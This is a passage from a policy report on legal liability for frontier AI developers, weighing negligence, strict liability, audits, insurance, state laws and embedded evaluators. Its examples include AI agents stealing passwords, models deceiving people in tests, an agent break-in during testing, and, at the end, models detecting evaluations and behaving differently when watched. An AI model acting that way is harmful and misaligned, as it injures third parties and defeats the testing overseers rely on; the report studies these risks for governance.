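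Ramakrishnan answers that a subsidy would have to target specific kinds of questions. Suppose the government pays the developer in the medicine example $10 million a year to support useful AI. The developer receives the money whether or not its model answers questions about doses. Answering them still brings in $1 million and costs $2 million in damages, so the model still refuses. To change that, the government would have to pay more than $1 million specifically for answering those questions, and set a different sum for questions about computer code, legal rights and everything else people ask. He thinks no legislature is likely to set up such a scheme and doubts that officials could run one. If the government instead reimbursed developers after each lawsuit, it would in effect be compensating the victims itself, and he sees no reason to make them sue a developer first.

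Ramakrishnan traces an older and harsher reply to *Powell v. Fall*, an English case of 1880. The judge thought that if a dangerous machine did not earn enough to pay for the damage it caused, the public was better off without it. This reasoning works if the owner's earnings reflect everything the machine is worth to others. Ramakrishnan thinks they often don't, and that fear of liability has driven some vaccines off the market. For AI, he expects less visible distortions, such as a developer choosing to serve businesses rather than the public because the public includes more people with mental illness.

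His answer to the subsidy proposal is convincing for models that give information to millions of people. It matters less for an agent that steals a password, since hardly anyone benefits from the theft. Without a subsidy, a legislature could keep negligence for answers to users' questions and apply strict liability to theft and fraud by agents.

Under negligence, even a careful developer may train its model to refuse too much, because juries make mistakes and trials are expensive. Ramakrishnan wants judges to dismiss many misuse claims early, for instance by ruling that developers owe no duty of care in that type of case. Judges already do this for car dealers, who have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences. Such rulings would protect useful answers, but they would also remove the legal reward for every precaution against that kind of misuse, visible or hidden, including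 testing.

### Whether a release can be careless

Weil's case against negligence relies partly on the idea that courts examine how carefully a company does something but not whether it should do it at all. The law professor Stephen Gilles questioned this distinction in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* (1992), pointing out that people can describe many risky decisions either way. Ramakrishnan applies the point to AI. If a company releases a model that still has a substantial risk of stealing passwords, a court could describe the company as releasing too many models or as releasing them carelessly. He finds the second description more natural.

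He cites cases in which judges were willing to ask the question. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people could not play there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

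Courts do leave some decisions alone. Few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops, even though the extra miles put pedestrians at risk. Ramakrishnan attributes this mainly to social norms, under which people tolerate ordinary driving. He sees no similar tolerance for a company that releases a model knowing it may behave dangerously in ways nobody can predict. He thinks a developer that defended itself by saying it had been unable to reduce the risk would invite punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct.

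These precedents show that Weil overstates the limit on courts, but not that courts would control releases well. The standard in *Lance* is extreme, since a drug can be too risky for many patients without being too harmful for everyone. A business agent that helps most of its customers and occasionally steals from a stranger would easily pass that test. The cricket example concerns whether to play on a particular ground, which is easier to decide than whether a developer should sell 10,000 subscriptions or 6,000.

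The argument also does little to solve the problem of hidden care. The agent's release is public, so a court can ask whether it was justified. But to answer, the court needs to know how large the remaining risk was and what the developer had done to find out, so it still has to judge the testing. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. This is the defence available to the company with documented testing in the earlier example, and the jury would have to decide whether the testing was adequate.

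### Losses that negligence leaves out

The delivery company in the furniture shop example faces another difficulty, even if it can prove that the developer tested badly. Negligence law mainly protects people against bodily injury and property damage, and it imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case, in which a model repeatedly gets into someone's online database. The model damages nothing, but the owner has to spend a great deal to understand and guard against the threat. He concludes that the owner would currently have no claim in tort.

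A general duty to avoid causing financial loss would be too broad, since almost any business decision can cost someone money. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. In the database case, a court would use the federal hacking statute to define the duty. The plaintiff would have to prove that the developer had been careless, but not that the agent intended anything.

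He offers several reasons for judges to take this step. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. The developer also made the agent, so it is more closely connected to the wrong than a programming teacher is to a fraud later committed by a student. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had cheated them, although their loss was purely financial. The bank knew or should have known that the employee was at special risk of committing fraud. A developer whose tests have shown its models deceiving people is in a similar position.

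For most thefts by agents, the incentives under negligence depend on this reform. Without a duty that covers the $2 million, the developer owes the delivery company nothing no matter how carelessly it tested, so negligence gives it no incentive to take either hidden or documented care. The Rhode Island bill would face the same obstacle if courts decided that a person who did what the agent did would not have committed a tort.

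### Inferring carelessness from behaviour

Negligence law already lets juries infer carelessness from some accidents. Under *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a plaintiff can win without identifying the defendant's mistake if accidents of that type ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Product liability has a counterpart, the malfunction doctrine. Many states that apply it treat an obvious malfunction as enough evidence of a defect to reach a jury. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a version of the malfunction doctrine in negligence cases involving AI.

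The plaintiff would first show that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way. The judge would then have to let the jury decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The jury could find the developer careless even if the plaintiff offered no expert testimony or internal documents, but it would not have to, and the developer could present its own evidence. Under a stronger version of this rule, the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

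Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, which covers the stolen password. It could ask whether the behaviour violated clear safety expectations, and he would count society's expectations as well as the customer's. This would help the delivery company, which never saw the developer's warnings. A court could also ask whether the model departed from the developer's specific intentions. That definition risks Geistfeld's perfection tax, because a company could avoid malfunctions by promising less. Ramakrishnan partly addresses this problem by including intentions that a developer would be negligent not to have.

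He proposes the doctrine mainly to save victims money. He expects that people harmed by outrageous behaviour could usually find evidence of carelessness, but that the cost of finding it would lower their settlements and stop some from suing. Suitable experts may also be hard to hire, because many independent testers of frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and their organisations need those companies' permission to examine new models.

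The doctrine would also reward hidden care. In the earlier example, documented testing costs $2 million and leaves a 6% chance of a $100 million accident. Testing more deeply, in ways the jury cannot see, costs another $1 million and lowers the chance to 3%. Let q be the probability that a jury finds against the developer after an accident despite its documented testing. Assume for now that q is the same for deep and shallow testing, since the jury cannot tell them apart, and that the developer pays the full $100 million when it loses.

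| Chance of losing, q | Developer's bill with documented testing only | Developer's bill with hidden depth added | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.0m | $3.0m | Documented testing only |
| 20% | $3.2m | $3.6m | Documented testing only |
| 33⅓% | $4.0m | $4.0m | Equal |
| 50% | $5.0m | $4.5m | Add hidden depth |
| 100% | $8.0m | $6.0m | Add hidden depth |

Hidden depth costs $1 million and lowers expected damages from q × $6 million to q × $3 million, so it pays for itself when q is greater than one third. The first row is the simple negligence rule, under which documented testing is a complete defence, and the last row is strict liability.

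More generally, a developer gains from taking a hidden precaution that costs c and prevents expected harm of b if q × b is greater than c. When q is 50%, the developer takes hidden precautions that prevent more than $2 of harm per dollar spent. It omits those that prevent between $1 and $2, although they are worth their cost to society. A malfunction doctrine would therefore lead developers to take the hidden precautions that prevent the most harm per dollar, and strict liability would add the less valuable ones that are still worth their cost.

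The jury must also accept that carelessness caused the harm, which is hard to show if nobody has identified the careless act. Weil argues that many negligence claims will fail for this reason. Even a plaintiff who proves that the developer skipped some tests must show that those tests would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. If courts applied this reasoning to AI developers, a company found to have tested shallowly would pay for all its accidents, including those that deeper testing would have missed.

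### Negligence or partial strict liability

As long as q does not depend on the developer's hidden care, the malfunction doctrine works like strict liability for a fraction q of the harm. The developer pays that fraction on average, even if its testing was excellent. *Liability for Robots I* introduces a formal model of rules that deliberately blend negligence with strict liability. The malfunction doctrine could produce a similar blend through jury verdicts.

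Liability works more like true negligence if juries can at least sometimes tell deep testing from shallow testing. Suppose deep testing costs an extra $1 million, and a developer that tests shallowly loses 30% of its cases, for expected damages of $1.8 million. If a developer that tests deeply also loses 30%, the deeper testing saves it only $900,000 and isn't worth the cost. If it loses only 20%, its expected damages fall to $600,000, a saving of $1.2 million, so it pays for the deeper testing. Juries that judge testing imperfectly can therefore still make deep testing worthwhile if they find against deep testers less often than shallow ones.

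Ramakrishnan justifies the inference by arguing that a serious malfunction is strong evidence of negligence. Either the developer failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or it knew about the danger and released the model anyway. In the example, the strength of this evidence depends on how many developers test shallowly. Of every 100 companies that test shallowly, 6 have an accident, compared with 3 of every 100 that test deeply. If the two groups are the same size, two thirds of accidents come from shallow testers, and a jury that blames the developer is right more often than not. This holds as long as more than a third of developers test shallowly.

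If the doctrine led nearly every developer to test deeply, nearly every accident would come from a company that had done nothing wrong. Juries that still inferred carelessness would then in effect be imposing strict liability. If they stopped inferring it, developers would lose their reason to pay for deep testing.

Ramakrishnan accepts that his reform brings negligence closer to strict liability in practice. He still prefers it to strict liability, partly because a developer that can avoid liability by taking care has some reason to prevent even disasters too large for it to pay for. The choice between his two versions also matters, because q will approach 100% if the developer has to prove that it took reasonable care and neither side can prove how good the testing was.

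A different kind of presumption would depend on the developer's conduct instead of the agent's. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway* proposes a set of predetermined duties, which might include monitoring, built-in emergency brakes and continuing to issue patches. A company that failed to meet them would be liable, while one that met them would be judged under existing tort rules. Companies would know in advance what the law required, and a court could easily check compliance with most of the duties. But the presumption would give companies no added reason to test more deeply than the duties required.

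### What negligence trials reveal

A negligence trial can also punish a company by exposing its conduct to the public. To prove fault, plaintiffs' lawyers demand internal documents and question employees, and what they find may reach customers, journalists and regulators. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira give this as an argument for negligence in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022). Under strict liability, the lawyers have less reason to investigate how the company made its decisions.

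This could reward some precautions that a court cannot assess. A jury may be unable to decide whether a test programme was adequate, but customers can change supplier on weaker evidence. Suppose news of shallow testing would cost the developer $200 million in sales, and lawyers have an even chance of uncovering it after an accident. With a 6% chance of an accident, shallow testing carries an expected loss of $6 million in sales, six times the cost of deeper testing. The effect depends on whether customers care, and a monopolist would have less to fear. Ramakrishnan cites several empirical studies that found that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court, and research on car recalls that found that private lawsuits helped bring defects to light.

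He has two doubts about using this argument against his malfunction doctrine. First, he thinks it would be unfair to make a victim who very probably deserves compensation pay for a long investigation just because the public would benefit from the results. Second, he expects lawyers to investigate anyway, since evidence of outrageous conduct can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for suffering. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release its model a day before a competitor's, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. Several other families have made similar allegations. All of these are unproven, but they show that plaintiffs are looking closely at the depth of testing.

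The second doubt also weakens Jacob and Shapira's case against strict liability, because punitive damages would be available under that rule too. Negligence suits also often end before much information comes out. Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a prominent suicide case and four related ones. A company that expects lawyers to read its files also has a reason to keep fewer written records.

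### One rule or several

Some other recent critics of strict liability for AI would not replace it with negligence alone. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) rejects applying strict liability to AI as a whole, because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. He would rely on negligence and product liability for most harms, but wants legislators to write specific rules for activities that could cause a catastrophe. That leaves room for a strict liability statute aimed at the most dangerous models.

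Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, agrees with Ramakrishnan that tort law needs refinement more than replacement, and that AI's external benefits are one reason to adjust it. But one of his refinements would expand strict liability by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a company is liable without fault. Ramakrishnan thinks that label probably doesn't fit, because a manufacturing defect usually affects a single item, while a badly trained model has the same flaw in every copy. If courts followed Herbosch, developers would benefit from checking their data carefully even where nobody could verify the checks, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the data were inadequate.

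Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue against a single rule. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm. They don't think the opacity of AI models prevents courts from applying negligence, because a court can judge whether the defendant acted reasonably without knowing what went on inside the model. This rebuts the claim that negligence can't be applied to AI, but it doesn't resolve the narrower worry that courts cannot judge the quality of some precautions.

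A mixed system could also use strict liability where hidden precautions matter most. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that for some kinds of AI, making the business pay without proof of fault can encourage more safety innovation than negligence does. He would set up a federal compensation scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, that would pay fixed benefits and replace state tort claims for the harms it covered. For financial and legal AI he would keep existing tort and fiduciary rules, which include strict liability when a system fails to carry out an instruction properly.

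Ramakrishnan himself is open to a narrow form of strict product liability for outrageous malfunctions. He accepts that it might give developers stronger reasons to take precautions when they can afford to pay the damages, and that it would do little to suppress useful behaviour. For an agent that steals a password, his position is fairly close to Weil's. Under the Rhode Island bill, a developer would pay whenever the victims proved what the statute requires, while under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine it would pay only when a jury blamed it. Nobody yet knows how often juries would do so, and in the example the developer does the hidden testing only if they would in more than a third of cases.

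## The case for regulation alongside liability

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but doesn't expect any liability rule to govern frontier AI by itself. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their models' risks, and that officials or independent experts should have the power to check this work before harm occurs. On this view, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters less than what developers must do in advance.

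He has moved towards this position. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that these capabilities are emerging while understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage.

### Creating the record before the accident

If the developer in the furniture shop example never studied why its agent steals passwords, a judge cannot recreate that evidence two years later. A legal duty to investigate would produce the research, and a duty to document it would preserve the reasons for each decision. If the developer also had to admit outside auditors, someone competent would see the testing as it happened. Liability alone may discourage such work, because a company's own findings can help the people who sue it.

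An auditor's evidence could make negligence liability work better. In the earlier example, deeper testing cost $1 million and was worth buying if a court would detect shallow testing more than one time in six and award full damages. An auditor who had watched the tests might well raise the chance of detection above that level. A regulator could also act without waiting for an accident. If auditors had an even chance of spotting shallow testing, a fine above $2 million would make deeper testing cost less than the expected fine.

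*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which Weil's article answered two years later, calls tort law important but subsidiary. One of its arguments concerns overconfidence. Suppose three developers could each release the same agent for a profit of $4 million before damages, and its true chance of causing a $100 million accident is 6%. They estimate the chance at 2%, 6% and 10%. Under strict liability, only the developer that estimates 2% releases the agent, because it expects to pay $2 million in damages. The release imposes $6 million of expected harm for a $4 million gain. A legal testing requirement would bind that developer whatever it believed about the risk.

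Van der Merwe and colleagues would still keep liability. Courts can respond to each case as technology changes, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. The prospect of damages also gives companies a reason to obey rules that regulators have trouble enforcing. They suggest that legislatures could stop negligence law from discouraging research by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, treating this work as evidence of care, or applying strict liability to certain risks.

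### The lesson from cyber insurance

Supporters of liability often expect insurers to encourage precautions. An insurer that had to pay for an agent's thefts could charge careful developers less, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers probably won't do this.

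In 2002, California became the first state to make companies report breaches of personal data. Lawsuits followed, and companies bought insurance to cover them. By 2012 the federal government hoped insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked, then offer discounts to customers who adopted them. Insurers mostly sent questionnaires instead. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if the encryption was poorly done. Since insurers couldn't measure a customer's security, most of them set premiums by revenue and industry. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

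An insurer can therefore have as much trouble as a jury in detecting hidden care. Suppose a developer is strictly liable but fully insured. The $3 million that deeper testing saves in expected damages goes to the insurer. Unless the insurer lowers the premium by more than the $1 million cost of the testing, the developer will skip the testing, just as it would under negligence. The problem is smaller for a developer that carries much of its own risk. Cyber insurers limit their cover and set high deductibles. If AI insurers did the same, a large developer would still gain something from preventing accidents.

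Insurance can also reduce the evidence available about safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that the lawyers whom insurers provide after a cyberattack sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, in case plaintiffs obtain the record. Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require audits, tests and reports of harm. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards work, so the history they describe supports compulsory reporting more strongly than detailed safety rules.

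Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic about the same history. They note that cyber insurance has become a $16.6 billion business in the United States, and they expect AI insurance to grow similarly. Both accounts could be right, since insurers can sell many policies without making their customers safer. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) gives cyber insurers some credit for improving their security advice as claims accumulated. But Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's policy advisers that insurance probably wouldn't make companies bear the costs of their risks unless the companies were liable.

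### What documentation can show

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful developers would benefit from keeping records that outsiders can check. American courts may consult voluntary standards when they decide what reasonable care is, so a developer that documents its work against a recognised standard has evidence to show a jury. The proposal is based on aviation, where software makers must document their work from design to maintenance so that regulators can audit it. But an auditor has less to trace in an AI model, because nobody writes the part that leads it to use a stolen password, whereas aircraft engineers can specify what each part of a program should do.

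Formal records may reveal little. The same paper gives the example of Japan's nuclear companies and officials, who complied with formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while overlooking uncomfortable facts. Kierans and colleagues therefore want companies to record why they accepted a risk, as well as which checks they completed. An outsider can challenge a written reason more easily than a ticked box. A company could still come up with a good reason after making its decision, which is one argument for having an auditor present when it decides.

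### What the state laws require

California has gone furthest in writing such duties into law, but its audit system is still voluntary for developers.

| Law | Main requirement | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 813 | The state approves expert auditors, whom developers may choose to hire | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
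| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state and meet independence rules | Registry due in 2027, with registration compulsory from 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Audits begin in 2028 |

SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and then holds the developer to it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). If a developer promises three months of testing, officials can check that it tested for that long, but they may learn little about how inventive the testers were. The law's whistleblower protection could reveal more, because some engineers may report a serious risk that poor testing left in place.

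The Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law caps them at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. The cap equals the cost of the deeper testing in the example, so one such fine could not make the testing worth buying. New York's published plans and incident reports have similar limits to California's. Illinois's audits could reveal more if the auditors judge the quality of a developer's tests, and not only whether the developer followed its plan.

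California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, makes a company's decision to undergo an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A developer could therefore use an audit to prove that it tests deeply, but one that tests shallowly can decline to be audited. If audits become common, jurors may wonder why it declined.

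AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which could preserve evidence for a later trial. Auditors must also describe the limits of each audit and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. But the covered audits concern compliance with state law, so unless another law requires deep testing, an auditor could approve a developer that does very little of it.

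On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would close several of these gaps. They would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies, so that developers could not pick lenient ones (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). All of these changes need legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

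### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. This arrangement could reveal more about hidden care than any other current one, because an evaluator can watch the tests and question the people who run them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its expertise in such evaluations, but it is right about the timing, since the agents in that incident were still in testing.

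Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees are taking part, and Anthropic may ask them to remove information in agreed categories but may not block publication (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*). The access excludes user data, legal material and details of model architecture.

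Other arrangements are less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic directly pays its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already had a commercial partnership with it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks companies not to embed organisations with which they do other significant business. Even a nonprofit can feel some pressure. A METR employee told California senators that auditors want to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them.

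On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI made these promises voluntarily, so an evaluator who asks for more access has no law to rely on.

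### Four penalties for failing to look

Ramakrishnan suggests four ways in which legislatures could use lawsuits to encourage investigation. He presents them as possibilities worth considering, not as finished proposals.

A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident. Suppose disclosing the password theft would make the developer pay the delivery company $2 million. If the developer stays silent, the company has a one in four chance of finding out and winning, so silence costs the developer $500,000 on average. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the extra damages exceeded $6 million, three times the loss. A legislature could instead impose extra damages only on developers that had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose such incidents.

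He would also consider extra damages for a developer that had not periodically hired competent, independent experts to investigate the relevant risks. In the earlier example, a developer with documented testing has a 6% chance of a $100 million accident. If juries find against it in 20% of cases, its expected damages are $1.2 million. Doubling the damages for developers that had not hired such experts would add another $1.2 million, so the developer would pay up to that much for them even if they prevented no accidents. Doubling the damages would add nothing if documented testing were a complete defence, so this penalty works only under a liability rule that sometimes holds such a developer liable.

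After a catastrophe, the developer's officers and directors could be personally liable if the developer had hired no such experts. They could also be liable if the developer had omitted a concrete precaution that at least one comparable company used, and the omission plausibly caused the disaster. In that case, the company could also face penalties or extra damages. Personal liability would give executives a reason to care about harms too large for the company to pay for.

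A court can easily find out whether a developer hired an evaluator, so these penalties partly replace a hidden precaution with a visible one. But a developer could hire an excellent evaluator and show it very little, and the court would have to judge the quality of the investigation. The penalty for omitting another company's precaution would work for a password filter but do less for inventive testing, which is hard to describe as a concrete precaution and may be unknown to competitors. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes would fully overcome the incentive not to investigate, which is one reason he wants regulators to act before harm occurs.

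### Weil's reply

Weil doubts that regulators could write good rules, because they understand frontier models less well than the companies that train them. They would also have to estimate risks and costs before anything had gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. He expects some rules to be too strict and others too lax. He thinks the clearly worthwhile rules would mostly require precautions that a liable developer would take anyway.

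He also argues that regulation can make companies adopt established practices but gives them little reason to look for better ones. A law that required only documented testing would, by itself, have the same weakness as simple negligence.

The argument that regulators know too little is weaker against a duty to investigate and admit evaluators, because officials would not need to know in advance which test would reveal that an agent steals passwords. Someone would still have to judge whether the developer had looked hard enough, but an experienced evaluator who had watched the work could do this better than a legislator or a juror.

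Inspections don't answer the argument about innovation, however, because a developer can satisfy an inspector and stop there. This is a good reason to keep liability alongside regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that if following the rules made companies immune from lawsuits, they would have less reason to exceed the rules, and safety practices could stop improving. California legislators considered a different remedy in SB 813. The version before an Assembly committee in July 2026 would have created an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, with a review at least once a year. Such a standard could reward better practices once experts had recognised them, but it would not reward a developer for a precaution that nobody else had thought of.

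Weil accepts some regulation where liability works badly, such as rules to protect models from theft by foreign governments. He would also require developers of potentially dangerous models to buy liability insurance, or have enough capital to cover the risk themselves, before deploying a model. He admits that this requirement is partly regulation. A developer without enough capital would then have to persuade a cautious insurer to cover its model. But the insurer could reward hidden care only if it could tell a thoroughly tested model from a superficially tested one, and cyber insurers mostly failed at the equivalent task.

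## Which precautions a court can verify

A jury sees only one company and one accident, so it may judge precautions no better than the cyber insurers. The more useful care the jury cannot assess, the more this weakens negligence. In the earlier example, hidden depth accounted for half the value of the developer's care and all of strict liability's advantage over negligence.

The hidden share at a real AI company is unknown, but one can estimate it roughly by taking the precautions one at a time and working out what a plaintiff could prove about each.

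### Four questions about proof

A court can verify a precaution more easily if there is a dated record from before the harm and if an outsider can repeat the measurement. A test log from March carries more weight than an engineer's memory of March, because by the time of the trial the engineer knows what went wrong and who is suing. If the developer claims that its filter blocks 99% of stolen passwords, the plaintiff's expert can try a thousand of them, but the expert has no test to rerun if the claim is that the developer's testers were inventive.

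A court needs a benchmark to judge how much of a precaution is enough. The 400 hours on the developer's timesheet mean little unless someone can explain why a careful company would have run 300 or 3,000. Precautions also differ in whether the victim can show that they would have prevented the harm. The password filter would have stopped the theft from the delivery company, but another month of testing might have stopped it or might have found a different problem.

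The table applies these questions to an American lawsuit against a developer that keeps ordinary business records. The questions and ratings are original to this report, so a lawyer or engineer could reasonably change several entries.

| Precaution | Dated record? | Can an outsider repeat it? | Benchmark for enough? | Can the victim link it to the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety policy | Yes | Yes, by reading it | Partly, where a statute lists the contents | Rarely |
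| Existence of tests | Yes | Usually, if the developer kept the model and the test | Partly | Sometimes |
| Depth of tests | Partly (hours and number of runs) | Partly | No | Rarely |
| Propensity research | Partly (papers and internal notes) | Partly | No | Rarely |
| Monitoring software | Yes | Often, by running old logs through it | Little so far | Often |
| Monitoring staff | Yes (rotas and response times) | No | Little so far | Sometimes |
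| Robustness training | Partly | Only the resulting behaviour | No | Rarely |
| Limits on access | Yes | Yes | Often, from security standards | Often |
| Release decision | Yes, if someone wrote down the reasons | No | No | Yes |

Limits on access are the easiest precaution to litigate. Whether the agent could reach passwords that the customer had not supplied is a yes-or-no question, and security experts have argued about such limits in court for years. It is just as easy to prove that a written policy existed, but much harder to prove that it affected a theft, because a policy works only if it is followed.

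The causal link is unusually obvious for release decisions, because the agent would not have robbed anyone if the developer had kept it off the market. It is harder to decide whether the release was reasonable. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether courts would consider that question, and a court that did would have no benchmark to start from.

Three of the nine precautions in the table are mostly hidden, namely test depth, propensity research and robustness training. The precautions differ in value, so the hidden share of their total value may not be a third. If everyone knows that agents steal passwords, limiting access removes most of the danger, and a court can check the limit. If nobody has seen the behaviour before, the developer could learn that there is something to limit only through deep testing or propensity research. The hidden share is therefore probably small for familiar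 failures and large for new ones.

### How a lawsuit changes the answers

Discovery is a strong tool for American plaintiffs because it can make hidden precautions visible. Before trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. An email in which a tester complains that the password tests are too easy would be better evidence of how thorough the testing was than any record of the hours spent on it. But discovery works better against scandalous testing than against mediocre testing, because people seldom write emails about unimaginative work. Federal rules also limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case, so a judge is unlikely to order a developer to hand over every training record for a $2 million claim.

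Logs matter most for verifying monitoring and access. If the weekend's log still exists, an expert can run it through a monitoring program and see whether the program would have raised an alarm on Saturday morning. A company must preserve its records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a federal judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that routinely deletes its logs after thirty days, before anyone has complained, therefore risks little.

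Expert witnesses can supply the missing benchmark. Federal judges first check whether an expert's method is reliable, for instance whether others can test it and how often it gives wrong answers. An expert on access controls can cite published standards, but both sides' experts on test depth have mostly experience and opinion to offer.

Confidentiality hides some evidence from later plaintiffs. A judge can let the plaintiff's experts read a developer's trade secrets on condition that nobody else sees them, but the next plaintiff then has to find and pay experts to learn the same things again. A settlement usually has the same effect. If courts published what they learned about good testing, benchmarks would build up over time, as they have for surgeons and engineers. Compulsory audits would speed this up if the auditors judged quality and courts could use their findings.

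### What developers disclose

Before a lawsuit, outsiders can see little of this evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It looked for 45 items on each agent, eight of which concerned safety, including guardrails, internal evaluations and outside testing. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety items across all agents.

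Developers disclosed safety policies more often than safety results. Half of the 30 agents came with a reference to a safety framework, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's published account of a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just its model. This gap is serious because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, dangerous behaviour can come from an agent's tools, memory and planning as well as from its model.

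Disclosure ranged from all eight safety items for Anthropic's Claude Code to only one of the eight for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. Agents for businesses, the type that the furniture shop would use, had the most gaps, with information missing on 66% of their safety items. On these platforms, the evidence may also be split between companies. The platform cannot foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers cannot inspect the model. A plaintiff might need discovery from the shop, the platform and the developer to reconstruct what happened over one weekend.

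The index counts only what companies publish. A developer may test thoroughly and publish nothing, and discovery could then uncover the tests. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, and although they invited every company to correct its entries, only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The index therefore does not show that most developers are careless, but it does show that customers and insurers lack the published evidence they would need to reward careful ones, which leaves more of the task of encouraging care to the law.

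### When a model recognises the test

Even a published result can mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a way to measure such detection, describes how tests can overstate or understate a model's safety. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

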